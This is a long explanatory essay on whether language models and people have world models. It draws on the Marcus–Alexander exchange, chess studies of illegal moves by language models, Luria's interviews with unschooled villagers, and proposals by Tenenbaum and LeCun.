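# World models and common sense in people and language models: a distinct ability, or heuristics that approximate an ideal

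## The question and where it comes from

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can update and use to work out what is true or what would happen. Psychologists have credited people with such models since the 1940s. Researchers now disagree about whether language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have them too. Some who defend language models also doubt that human thinking contains such orderly representations, so the disagreement now extends to human thinking.

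An early example in the argument dates from August 2020, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote short, unfinished stories to test GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had presented that May. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. In one story you are a defence lawyer who is due in court. Your suit trousers are badly stained, but your bathing suit is clean and very stylish, a piece of French couture you were given for your birthday. The prompt ends as you decide what to wear. GPT-3 completed the sentence with the bathing suit and added a bailiff who escorts you to the courtroom. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* also includes a second run, at a setting that makes the choice of words more random. In that version you again wear the bathing suit, because it is clean, stylish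 and "your only other option".

Their record holds 157 tests, of which they marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They wrote the prompts to be hard, tried them beforehand on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones that the game handled well. The failures are real, but they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed. GPT-3 also handled another story about a court correctly. When a defence lawyer rushed in late and found the wrong judge and a defendant who was not the client, it continued that the lawyer was in the wrong courtroom.

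People drew opposite conclusions from such mistakes almost at once. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, their MIT Technology Review article on the tests, Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words go with other words but infers nothing from them about the world, including social norms such as the one against wearing a bathing suit in court. Stephen Downes, commenting on the article on his website, thought the mistakes were errors of language that happened to coincide with errors of fact, and looked to another tenfold increase in data to fix them. GPT-3 is now several generations old and is no guide to what current systems can do, but people still hold both views.

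### The basic terms

Engineers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had only the first stage of training, which is why Marcus and Davis gave it stories to continue. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), training it took several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for its predecessor, GPT-2. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. When people in this dispute talk about scale, they mean this kind of growth in computing, data and network size.

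Common sense is the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, people, time and causes that most adults share. Knowing that a bathing suit is inappropriate in court takes some common sense. Another question from the same tests of GPT-3 takes less. The speaker dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has not picked them up, and asks where they are. GPT-3 replied, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus had already asked GPT-2 this question, and it did no better. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020, he argued that predicting words differs from understanding them, and that keeping track of objects and events over time is central to how people understand both language and the world.

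A system could get the dry-cleaner question right in several ways. One is a lookup table, which stores a ready-made answer for each input, with no computation that links one answer to another. A table that pairs this question with "at the dry cleaner's" passes the test, but it can't answer a question about shoes at the cobbler's unless someone has entered that one too. Another is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives the right answer in many cases without representing why it is right. The rule "name the last place in the text" works for the clothes, the shoes and many other errands, but it fails if the speaker adds that she went on from the dry cleaner's to the library.

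A system with a world model would represent where the clothes are, however the story is worded. The term has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, a world model is a state representation, which records the current situation, such as that the clothes are at the cleaner's and their owner is at the library. The system updates it as new information arrives, so the owner's detour to the library doesn't change where it places the clothes. In the stronger sense, it is a transition model, which predicts what state follows from a given state and action. This lets a system also reason about things that have not happened, such as where the clothes will be if the owner's sister collects them tonight, or whether the suit will be available on Friday if the shop shuts on Thursday. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the general form as $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$,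 where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$, $A_t$ is the action, and $f$ is the function that the system has learned. If $S_t$ is "clothes at the cleaner's" and $A_t$ is the sister collecting them, $f$ should return "clothes with the sister".

Researchers disagree about what a system needs in order to have a world model. The definition in the survey *World Models* (2026) requires one module that compresses observations into a state and another that predicts how each action will change that state. By chaining these predictions, the system can simulate a whole course of events internally, which is called an "imagined rollout". The criteria in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) are easier to meet in this respect. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns the camera image into a position on a simplified floor plan and uses that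 position to work out the motor commands. The robot in this example doesn't have to predict anything. The criteria are demanding in another way, since the floor plan must not be a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about whether it has a world model, if one requires only a state and the other also requires predictions of how it changes.

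The idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes him as saying that such an organism "is able to try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and so act more safely and competently. Trying out alternatives in the head requires a transition model, which predicts what an action would lead to before it is taken, so Craik had the stronger kind of world model in mind from the start.

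Early AI researchers built such models by hand. SHRDLU, a program from the late 1960s, used a small model of a tabletop to answer questions about the blocks on it. The method did not work in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned it, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Interest returned when researchers found that neural networks could form internal approximations of their surroundings through training, without rules written by a programmer. It was still unclear how good these approximations were and whether they should be called models in Craik's sense.

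### The exchange of June 2022

The best-known version of this dispute took place in blog posts over about a week. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had described the silly mistakes of DALL-E, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions, and guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them. A reader who signs as Vitor thought this was naive. He believed such systems cannot do tasks that require "an actual internal world model", and he offered to bet on it.

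Alexander took the bet and explained why in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. He argued that the failures critics present as signs of a missing kind of intelligence keep disappearing in larger systems of the same type, usually within a year or two. He allowed that Marcus might still be right about some deeper deficiency, and claimed only that Marcus's examples did not reveal one.

In support, Alexander tried some of Marcus's old prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. The model now answered that the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. It still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit, but added that this would not normally be appropriate and that an apology might help. Alexander gave this answer half a mark. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, got a very similar answer, which added that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather, and marked it a failure.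 It is hard to call either grade wrong, since Alexander was rewarding the sign that the model had picked up something about courts, while Davis and Marcus were asking whether a sensible adult would ever give that answer.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He granted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up, but saw no reason to think anyone had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world". The newer systems had more data about how people string words together, so it might take three paragraphs to make them fail instead of one. He offered to bet that he and Davis would still manage it with GPT-4.

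In his second essay, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander took Marcus to be saying that anyone who could model the world would never make mistakes as ridiculous as GPT's, so GPT must lack a specific skill that somebody will have to add. He replied that "humans only have world-models the same way we have utility functions". A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whatever has the higher expected number. On this account, people have complicated, messy patterns of thought that approximate the mathematical ideal when those patterns perform well. World-modelling would then be one of the deepest levels of pattern-matching, which a brain or a network might reach as it grows, without needing a separate part for it. Alexander put himself close to 50-50 on whether this view is right.

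In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus complained that Alexander had made him sound as if he claimed to have proof. He regarded the failures of very large and very expensive systems as evidence, strong enough that researchers should look seriously at other approaches, and believed a paradigm shift was probably necessary. He thought existing systems lacked the ability to build, question and reason about "long-term cognitive models of an ever-changing world", kept in a memory from which they could reliably retrieve things. He accepted two of the forecasts that Alexander had offered as bets, both about whether such a shift would come.

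### Three questions in one

By the end of that week, Marcus and Alexander were arguing about three separate questions. Marcus's first reply was about what language models have, Alexander's second essay was about what people have, and their bets were about whether anyone must deliberately add something to the models. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone could believe that people run real simulations in their heads and that a network will develop the same ability from enough text. Someone could also agree with Alexander that people merely approximate the ideal, and still want engineers to build an explicit model into a machine that must be more dependable than people. Marcus came close to this last position when he set aside Alexander's examples of faulty human reasoning. He observed in a footnote that nobody could claim to have built a general intelligence by making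 a machine that gets its arithmetic wrong. That is a fair point about what engineers should aim for, but it doesn't address Alexander's claim about people.

An adult who says that her clothes are at the dry cleaner's may be consulting a model of where her things are, or she may just be repeating a phrase that has been in her mind since yesterday. Because she would give the same answer either way, psychologists have to look for situations in which the two processes would produce different answers.

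The same difficulty applies to language models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a continuing central debate in natural language processing over whether these systems are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by their statistics without grasping their meaning, or have formed world models during training. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah considered it obvious that something like Craik's small-scale model exists deep within the networks. The magazine itself concluded that the networks seem to learn "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that work case by case and may contradict one another. The correct reply Alexander got about the clothes in 2022 is consistent with either view, and a lookup table could also have produced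 it.

In 2025, companies as much as scholars disagreed about whether a neural network needs anything added to form a world model. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself if a network saw enough video, three-dimensional simulation and other material besides text. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought it would take an entirely new architecture. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants to combine neural networks with symbolic systems that represent situations explicitly. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) says that LeCun and Goertzel, though opponents, both assume that intelligence requires sufficiently rich internal representations of the world, and it rejects that assumption. It argues that a representation has significance only through the people who interpret and use it, so making it richer brings it no closer to meaning. On this view, even a program with an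 accurate record of every garment in the shop would not mean anything by "at the dry cleaner's". This objection is about meaning, so someone could accept it and still ask whether the program will find the clothes.

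## The case that modelling the world is a distinct ability

Anyone who takes the bathing suit and the lost laundry as signs of a missing ability has to defend three claims. The first is that modelling the world is separable from predicting text, so a system could be very good at one and poor at the other. The second is that people have the ability. The third is that more training in prediction won't produce it, because otherwise the mistakes only show that a system needs more training. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander also attributed to Marcus the claim that even a model that answered every reasoning question correctly would be working like "a giant lookup table". The case is stronger without that claim, because it then predicts which questions such systems will get wrong.

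### Marcus's missing record

Marcus's *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025) defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some slice of the world. Many of his examples are ordinary software, such as a database of people's addresses or a video game's record of where each character is and what the player is carrying. He thinks readers build something similar when they follow a story. He and Davis had earlier used a scene from the children's book *Farmer Boy*, in which the boy Almanzo speaks to a Mr Thompson, who shouts and slaps his pockets. To understand the scene, a reader has to keep track of the boy, the man and a wallet. A world model can be incomplete, and even wrong in places, but it has to be stable enough to rely on. Marcus thinks even ants have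 one, which they use to find their way home.

Marcus's argument about consistency follows from this definition. If a program keeps everything about Mr Thompson in one entry, it answers every question about him from that entry, and changing the entry changes all later answers. Nobody can point to such an entry in a language model, or to a procedure that updates it. Marcus concludes that the model reconstructs each answer from fragments of text, so small differences in context can produce different answers about the same man.

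The weak step in Marcus's argument is inferring that a record doesn't exist because nobody can point to it. A network could hold a record in a form that is hard to find, and Marcus acknowledges one serious attempt to show this, in a network for the board game Othello. His case therefore depends mostly on how language models behave, and his main example is chess.

### Illegal moves in chess

Chess suits the argument because the rules never change and anyone can check whether a move is legal. A player needs to know which piece is on which square and to update that record after every move. Alan Turing built such a record into the chess program he designed in the 1940s.

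Marcus argues that a language model can get through the opening of a chess game without a world model. The first moves of a common opening such as the Ruy Lopez appear in so many published games that a system can repeat them from memory. By the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, and the system will rarely have seen the one it faces. If it has no record of the board, it should start to break the rules at this point, and Marcus reports that it does.

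He also points out that ChatGPT can state the rules it breaks. It correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made exactly that jump in a game that a reader sent him. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen. At Marcus's request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested o3 and got it to play an illegal move after only four moves in one game and six in another.

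Acher's games don't fit the argument as Marcus states it, since most games are still in the opening after six moves. They make more sense if what matters is how familiar the position is, because an opponent who plays strangely can leave the well-known lines almost at once. Strange positions may also have been scarce in training. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher, who are at least strong amateurs.

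Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested the effect of familiarity directly. They asked language models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third of these had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. To make another third, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the starting position and kept only results that the database did not contain. For the rest, they scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. The rules are the same on all these boards, so a player who has learned them should perhaps be slower on the strange ones, but no more likely to break them. The models made illegal moves at these rates:

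| Model | Familiar positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT rows count moves that the models wrote as a starting and a target square, while the other rows count moves in standard chess notation. Claude's 72% includes answers that reached a length limit, and without them it is 54.3%.

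Most of the table supports Marcus. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that current models have no robust representation of the chess world and rely on patterns tied to familiar positions. But GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in 500 positions missing from the database, which is harder to reconcile with that conclusion.

GPT-5's remaining errors were mostly failures to answer a check. Scattering the pieces left the side to move in check in 54% of positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the scattered positions with a check and in only 0.9% of those without one. It could therefore apply the rules for moving pieces on boards unlike anything in normal play. A person who overlooks a check on a chaotic board has an incomplete picture of the position, which is a much smaller fault than having none. GPT-5 needed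 about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an average scattered position, five times as many as for a familiar one.

No human players tried the same boards. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts and novices had to spot double checks, and made errors less than 1% of the time even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. That task was simpler, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would do on scattered boards.

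This test also doesn't fit Marcus's explanation, which is that the models lack a record of the board. Every question gave them the full position, and they misapplied the rules to it. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing his claim, because the models had to reconstruct the position from the moves alone. GPT-4o got worse at this as the games got longer, as Marcus would expect.

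The problem shrinks when ordinary software keeps the record of the board. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play whole games against an opponent that moved at random, and let them request the current board and a list of legal moves at every turn. Failures to follow the instructions, such as repeated attempts at illegal moves, still ended 71.9% of the games played by non-reasoning models, but only 24.4% of those played by reasoning models. The o3 model, which Acher had led into an error within six moves, won all 30 of its games at the medium setting with no such failures. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that illegal moves almost disappeared when the prompt listed the legal ones. Marcus could readily accept these results, since software kept the explicit record that the network had not reliably kept by itself.

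In ordinary games, language models now break the rules less often than his examples suggest. Most games in a 2025 exhibition between leading models ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, although The Spectator called the play "woeful". Specialised training helps further. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents a model called QUEEN whose first move was free of mistakes in 97.1% of 1,000 positions from human games. Those positions are of a familiar kind, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle scattered boards.

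A language model's failure is not evidence for Marcus if a system with the explicit record he wants fails in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), several models had to evaluate a chess position with a white pawn on the first rank, which the rules never allow. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast all gave it a score, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it as illegal. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, keeps exactly this kind of record of the board, and it gave the position a score too.

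### What networks learn from moves alone

Marcus says that chatbots break the rules of chess, and makes the stronger claim that they never work out a proper model of the board and the rules, despite millions of example games. Small networks trained only on chess are a better test of this claim, because researchers know exactly what data went into them.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on over 500 million positions, each paired with the move that Stockfish preferred, without giving it the rules. They removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, such as three queens. In ordinary test positions, all of the network's moves were legal. On boards with surplus pieces, 97.2% were legal, and even on artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights,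 90.2% were. A lookup table could not do this, because the training data contained no boards with surplus pieces. However, on the boards with extra knights, the network found Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time.

That network was given the whole board at every turn, so it needed to know the rules but didn't need to remember earlier moves. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained networks on the written moves of games, so the networks had to work out the position from the moves. When the side to move was in check, one network put 2% of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Another, trained on the same kind of games but without any training signal from replies to a check, put 48% on such moves.

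Marosi and Antal then found that a network can learn part of the rule about checks without learning the rest. They took a much smaller network that had seen only games without checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block. In other knight checks, the total probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. In positions where the only legal reply was to block the check, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. Someone who understood that the king must be safe after every move would have improved at both. This looks like a heuristic for one kind of check, though large networks may learn differently.

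Good results on human games can hide such gaps. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, used 10 million real games to train networks to report the exact position after every move. Medium-sized networks already had little room to improve on human games, but on games of random legal moves, some designs still did better than others at the largest size tested. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested networks with programs that play legal moves chosen to lead a network into making an illegal one. Every network failed at least once, although some ways of training and some choices of games made the networks much more reliable.

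Prediction training therefore teaches networks most of the rules of chess, and Marcus's "never" is too strong. But these networks can still make illegal moves, which a conventional chess program's code rules out. Whether they count as having a world model depends on how exact a world model has to be, and Marcus himself allows that world models are not always accurate or complete.

### Harry Shearer's nationality

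Marcus's other main example is ChatGPT's description of his friend Harry Shearer as a British actor and comedian. Shearer is American, and his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus presumes that ChatGPT's training data included all of the thousands of available articles about Shearer's life, yet the system failed to combine them into a stable picture of him.

If Marcus's explanation is right, and ChatGPT has no entry for Shearer but reconstructs him each time, the nationality it gives him should vary with the context of the question. Marcus writes that ChatGPT may call him British one day and American the next, but he gives no counts. If it called Shearer British every time, that would be weaker evidence for Marcus's explanation, because a system with a stable but wrong record would do the same.

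Marcus mentions what may be the best reply in a footnote. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt studied small sets of simple facts and argued that a language model can encode such facts faithfully but fail to decode them faithfully, and so give a wrong answer. If this happened with Shearer, the model had recorded the fact correctly and went wrong in turning it into an answer. Marcus suspects that the encoding will also fail when the facts become more numerous or complicated, but he presents this as an intuition.

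The difference between failing to retrieve knowledge and lacking it matters a great deal when judging whether an ability is missing, though it hardly matters to someone who has to trust the answer. A parent who calls one child by another's name has made a retrieval error, and nobody concludes that she can't tell her children apart.

### Tenenbaum's argument from early development

Even if Marcus were right about every example, he would have shown only what language models lack. The claim that people have a separate ability to model the world needs evidence about people and other animals. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who has spent 25 years building mathematical models of human thought, offers some in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), an essay in the journal *Daedalus*.

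Tenenbaum argues that intelligence starts with the capacity to model a changing world, infer its present state and the likely effects of one's actions, and choose accordingly. In his view, these are core functions of brains "that exist from the start", and they explain how people and animals learn so much from so little. Mice have brains about a thousand times smaller than ours, no language and no huge body of training data, yet they work out how to move and handle objects in situations they have never met. Children also think flexibly and learn quickly before they can talk, and Tenenbaum believes this is partly why they learn language so fast. On this account, language builds on world modelling, whereas the companies that scale up language models hope that training on language will produce a model of the world.

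He also has evidence that the two can be separate. Brain imaging suggests that language and other kinds of thinking use distinct systems, although these interact. Small language models such as GPT-2 predict the activity of the brain's language areas quite well, but do badly on tasks that also need causal reasoning or an understanding of other people. He thinks larger models are still uneven in a way that people are not. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders.

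The mouse shows that brains come with useful structure, but this could be a large set of inherited rules of thumb for moving and grasping rather than a general ability to build models. Fast learning also doesn't show where the structure came from. Marosi and Antal had withheld replies to check from their chess networks' training data. When they put these replies back, the networks reached a set level with less than 1% of the training data that a fresh network needed, or between 3% and 7.5% counting some steps to restart the training. A scrambled version of the rule took up to 16 times as much data as the real one. The networks learned quickly because of what they had already learned from the rest of the games. Evolution may have prepared the mouse in the same way that earlier training prepared the networks.

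Tenenbaum's evidence about people is more direct. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick built a program that reconstructs a stack of blocks from a picture and runs a rough physics simulation a few moments forward. Its predictions closely matched people's judgements of whether a tower would stay up. The same method also came close to their answers to a much less familiar question, whether more red or more yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A rule of thumb such as "tall, thin towers fall" would help with the first task but not much with the second, so the match on both tasks is a reason to think that people simulate, though not proof, because a different mental process could produce the same judgements.

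### What each of them would add

Marcus and Davis want explicit records, whose entries a programmer can find, read and correct. Marcus cites Stockfish as a working program that combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with conventional code, which keeps track of the board and generates the possible moves. But somebody has to decide what the entries are, which is easy for a chessboard and very hard for a courtroom or a kitchen. Hand-built models like SHRDLU's tabletop never worked beyond simple cases.

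Tenenbaum would add probabilistic programs, code that states what causes what and how likely each outcome is. He hypothesizes that people build a small model for the situation at hand, use it and discard it, rather than keeping one enormous model of everything. In a prototype he helped build, a language model takes a description of a sports contest, for example that Val and Gale lost a race to Sam and Kay, and writes a short program in which the result depends on each person's strength and effort. A separate procedure then works out how strong Sam probably is. If someone adds that a player has a stomach virus, the system adds this to the program as a new cause. Its judgements were closer to people's than those of the language model alone. However, he admits that wherever such programs predict human reasoning well, researchers wrote at least part of the code, and that nobody knows how the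 equivalent would get into a person's head.

Yann LeCun wants a network to learn its own world model, but from something other than text. Walker and Lyons cite his work among methods that learn by predicting images and video "in latent space", meaning the network predicts a compressed description of what comes next rather than every pixel. When a glass slides off a table, the network should predict that the glass will hit the floor and break, but need not predict where each splinter will land. On this view, the missing component is a learned predictor of abstract states.

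These proposals would represent the suit at the dry cleaner's in very different ways. Marcus and Davis would want an entry for the suit that gives its location and changes when the owner's sister collects it. Tenenbaum would expect a small program, written when the question comes up, that allows for the chance that the sister forgot the ticket. LeCun's system might have only a long list of numbers that changes in the right way when she leaves with the suit, with no identifiable entry for the suit itself.

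They also disagree about whether training in prediction can produce the ability. Tenenbaum doubts that world models will emerge from systems that start with only a mechanism for learning predictive patterns, although he calls scaling them up a bet worth making. LeCun relies on prediction but objects to what language models predict. Marcus isn't sure how LeCun defines a world model, and suspects that a function that only predicts the next state will not be enough for general intelligence. If a network learned from video to track everyday objects without mistakes, it would show that LeCun was right about what was missing and undermine much of Marcus's case for explicit records.

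## The case that "world model" describes heuristics working well

Marcus, Tenenbaum and LeCun would add different things to a language model, but all three think something is missing from it. Alexander questioned whether silly mistakes can show this. In his second essay of June 2022, he argued that people make similar mistakes in ordinary circumstances, when nobody would say they lack a part of the mind.

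### One process in different conditions

Alexander's argument starts with people who fail at reasoning that an alert, educated adult finds trivial, such as small children, dreamers, adults who aren't concentrating and people who have never been to school. He wrote that five-year-olds are "just doing the same processes, only worse", rather than missing a brain lobe or a neurotransmitter. He concluded that good and bad reasoning come from a single process, which works better with age, schooling, wakefulness and concentration.

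Alexander guessed that this process is predicting patterns. On his account, the brain starts by predicting whatever patterns reach it, builds layers of abstraction to predict them better, and ends up with some layers that look like formal logic. Modelling the world would be one of the deepest layers in both networks and brains. He compared this with his own arithmetic, since his brain is in some sense a supercomputer, yet he struggles to multiply three-digit numbers in his head because he has to use machinery that is really doing something else. GPT-3 also ran on a supercomputer and was only slowly getting better at multiplication.

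The argument is weakest where it infers from "nothing is missing" that "there is only one process". A sleeping cyclist can't ride a bicycle, but she still has the skill. People could likewise have a separate ability to model the world that sleep switches off and distraction weakens. Alexander saw this possibility and supposed that Marcus believed something like it. A contributor to the online discussion *Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* defends a similar view, that nearly everyone has a general reasoning algorithm, held back by the brain's limited computing power and by its incomplete control over instinct. Both views predict that tired people will make silly mistakes. Such mistakes are therefore a good reason not to infer from a blunder that someone lacks an ability, but they don't show what good reasoning consists of.

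### A child, a dream and a skimmed page

Much of Alexander's evidence is anecdote. He put Marcus's questions to "the local five-year-old", who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child in an informal test can't show how five-year-olds do in general, and a total score doesn't show which questions each of them got wrong. Comparing the percentages also assumes that all intelligent beings can be ranked on one scale, a common assumption that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes. A child who would let the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court may not know what people wear there, but she may still keep track of where her own shoes are.

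Just before his wedding, Alexander dreamt that his bride didn't turn up and that he married a friend to avoid disappointing the guests, which made complete sense to him at the time. He predicted that dreamers would do badly on Marcus's questions. He had not tested this, but it could be tested, since researchers had already managed to question people during their dreams. He also quoted an anonymous post from the message board 4chan, whose writer claimed to have tested prisoners and found that most people with low IQs couldn't say how they would have felt if they had skipped breakfast. The post deserves no weight, because Alexander admitted that he had no proof of who the writer was, though it fitted some of his experience of giving cognitive exams to patients.

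For adults who aren't concentrating, he relied on Sarah Constantin's 2019 essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. The GPT-2 samples that OpenAI released all looked normal to Constantin when she skimmed them, but when she read carefully she found unicorns that have one horn in one sentence and four in the next, a morning mist that clears as the day turns to dusk, and scientists who take samples of President Kennedy's brain from his chest. A few of her acquaintances saw nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws. Her own attention depended on her interests. She found a passage on Spanish history obviously absurd, while one about video games, which bore her, seemed fine.

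These are also personal observations, and they concern people who overlook nonsense, which is easier than producing it. A reader who misses the extra horns may never have pictured the animal. Constantin's essay supports Alexander's claim that adults often run on autopilot, but unlike him, she treats concentration as a different kind of thinking rather than more of the same. She thought that machine learning could match effortless pattern recognition, but that effortful attention and explicit reasoning were generally beyond it.

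### The villagers who would not discuss white bears

The most substantial evidence comes from the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who went to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in the early 1930s, while the state was collectivising farms and opening schools. Luria describes five groups of people in *The Making of Mind*. Illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who still farmed for themselves had little contact with the changes. The other three groups were women on short courses for kindergarten teachers, active workers on collective farms, and women at a teachers' school. Luria feared that strangers with odd questions would make people suspicious, so his team held sessions of half a day or more, with long conversations in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the problems gradually, as a kind of riddle.

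Some of the riddles were syllogisms, in which a conclusion follows from two premises. One kind put familiar things in a new place. The villagers heard that cotton grows well where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, and had to say whether cotton can grow there. The other kind was about things they had never seen. They heard that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya is in that region, and had to say what colour its bears are.

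The least schooled people often declined to answer even the question about cotton until the interviewer asked them to go only by what his words implied. They almost always refused to answer the one about bears. A 37-year-old villager said that he had seen a black bear and never any others, and that he didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. He added that a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear could be believed. A young Uzbek who was listening then gave the expected answer, that the bears must be white. People with some education drew such conclusions at once.

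Alexander concluded from these interviews that the mind starts with weaker abilities, rather than a clean ability to solve simple logical problems. In his view, people learn abstract thought from a culture that practises it, if they are old enough, clever enough and awake enough to absorb it.

A rival reading is that the villagers could reason well enough but refused the premises. Luria says much of this himself. He found that unschooled people "made excellent judgments about facts of direct concern to them" and drew the conclusions that logic required. They had difficulty when the premises did not come from their own experience. They mistrusted such premises and did not take them as universal, so they were left with three unconnected statements. But mistrust doesn't explain everything he saw. When Luria had people repeat the problem before answering it, some turned "precious metals do not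 rust" into a question, and one turned it into the claim that precious metals do rust. He concluded that these people had not acquired the syllogism as a tool.

Alexander quoted the dialogues in a shortened paraphrase by the IQ researcher James Flynn, who drew a much kinder conclusion from them. Mark Liberman (2008), in *One question, two answers, three interpretations*, reproduces Flynn's comment that "the peasants are entirely correct", since logic alone can't tell anyone about matters of fact. Liberman also reports Cosma Shalizi's reading of another dialogue, in which Luria told a man that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B. is in Germany, then asked whether B. has camels. The man thought it probably did. In the fuller record, he explains that a large city will have Kazakhs or Kirghiz living in it. If he also assumed that such people always keep camels, his conclusion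 follows. On this reading, the man reasoned validly from his own premise and ignored Luria's. Shalizi suggested that workers on the collective farms may have done better at the syllogisms partly because they were more willing to cooperate with the Russians.

The camel dialogue counts against treating Luria's problems as a test of world models, because a person can get the expected answer from the words alone, without knowing anything about camels or Germany. The man who reasoned from the size of the city to its inhabitants and their animals was using what he knew about cities. He was wrong about Germany, but his answer looks more like the use of a world model than the correct one does.

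Later experiments support the view that the villagers could have answered. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) gave illiterate adults without schooling and adults with a little schooling problems whose premises were unfamiliar or contradicted their everyday knowledge. With a minimal prompt, both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had. When told to imagine that the premises described a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and used the premises to justify their answers. The same approach worked with five-year-olds. In *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005) report that presenting problems as make-believe removed the difference between children who went to school and children who never had.

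Burnett and Medin (2008), in *Reasoning Across Cultures*, point out that a gap remained between the schooled and unschooled adults even with the planet. They suggest that schooling, or something that goes with it, gives people a lasting readiness to reason from premises they have no grounds to believe. They also warn that Luria's groups differed in so many ways, including work, social relations and general outlook, that nobody can say which difference mattered. Michael Cole and Sylvia Scribner, who did similar research in Liberia, found no evidence of a "primitive" logic.

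A remark about a distant planet can't give anyone a new ability mid-interview, so the unschooled adults must already have been able to reason from a premise. The remark changed whether they thought the question called for such reasoning. This counts against Alexander's use of Luria, because he presented the villagers as not yet having developed the ability. But it supports his more modest point that a wrong answer is poor evidence of a missing ability. GPT-3 may also have treated some of Marcus's prompts as a different kind of task.

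### What people do with the bathing suit

Surge AI, which does human evaluation for language model makers, tested this idea soon after the exchange by giving people some of the prompts on which Marcus had marked GPT-3 wrong. Fifteen people completed the story of the lawyer with the stained trousers. By the company's count, seven had the lawyer wear trousers, six chose the bathing suit and two avoided the issue. That count slightly overstates the support for GPT-3's answer, because in one of the bathing suit completions the lawyer tries to get the hearing postponed and goes to the beach.

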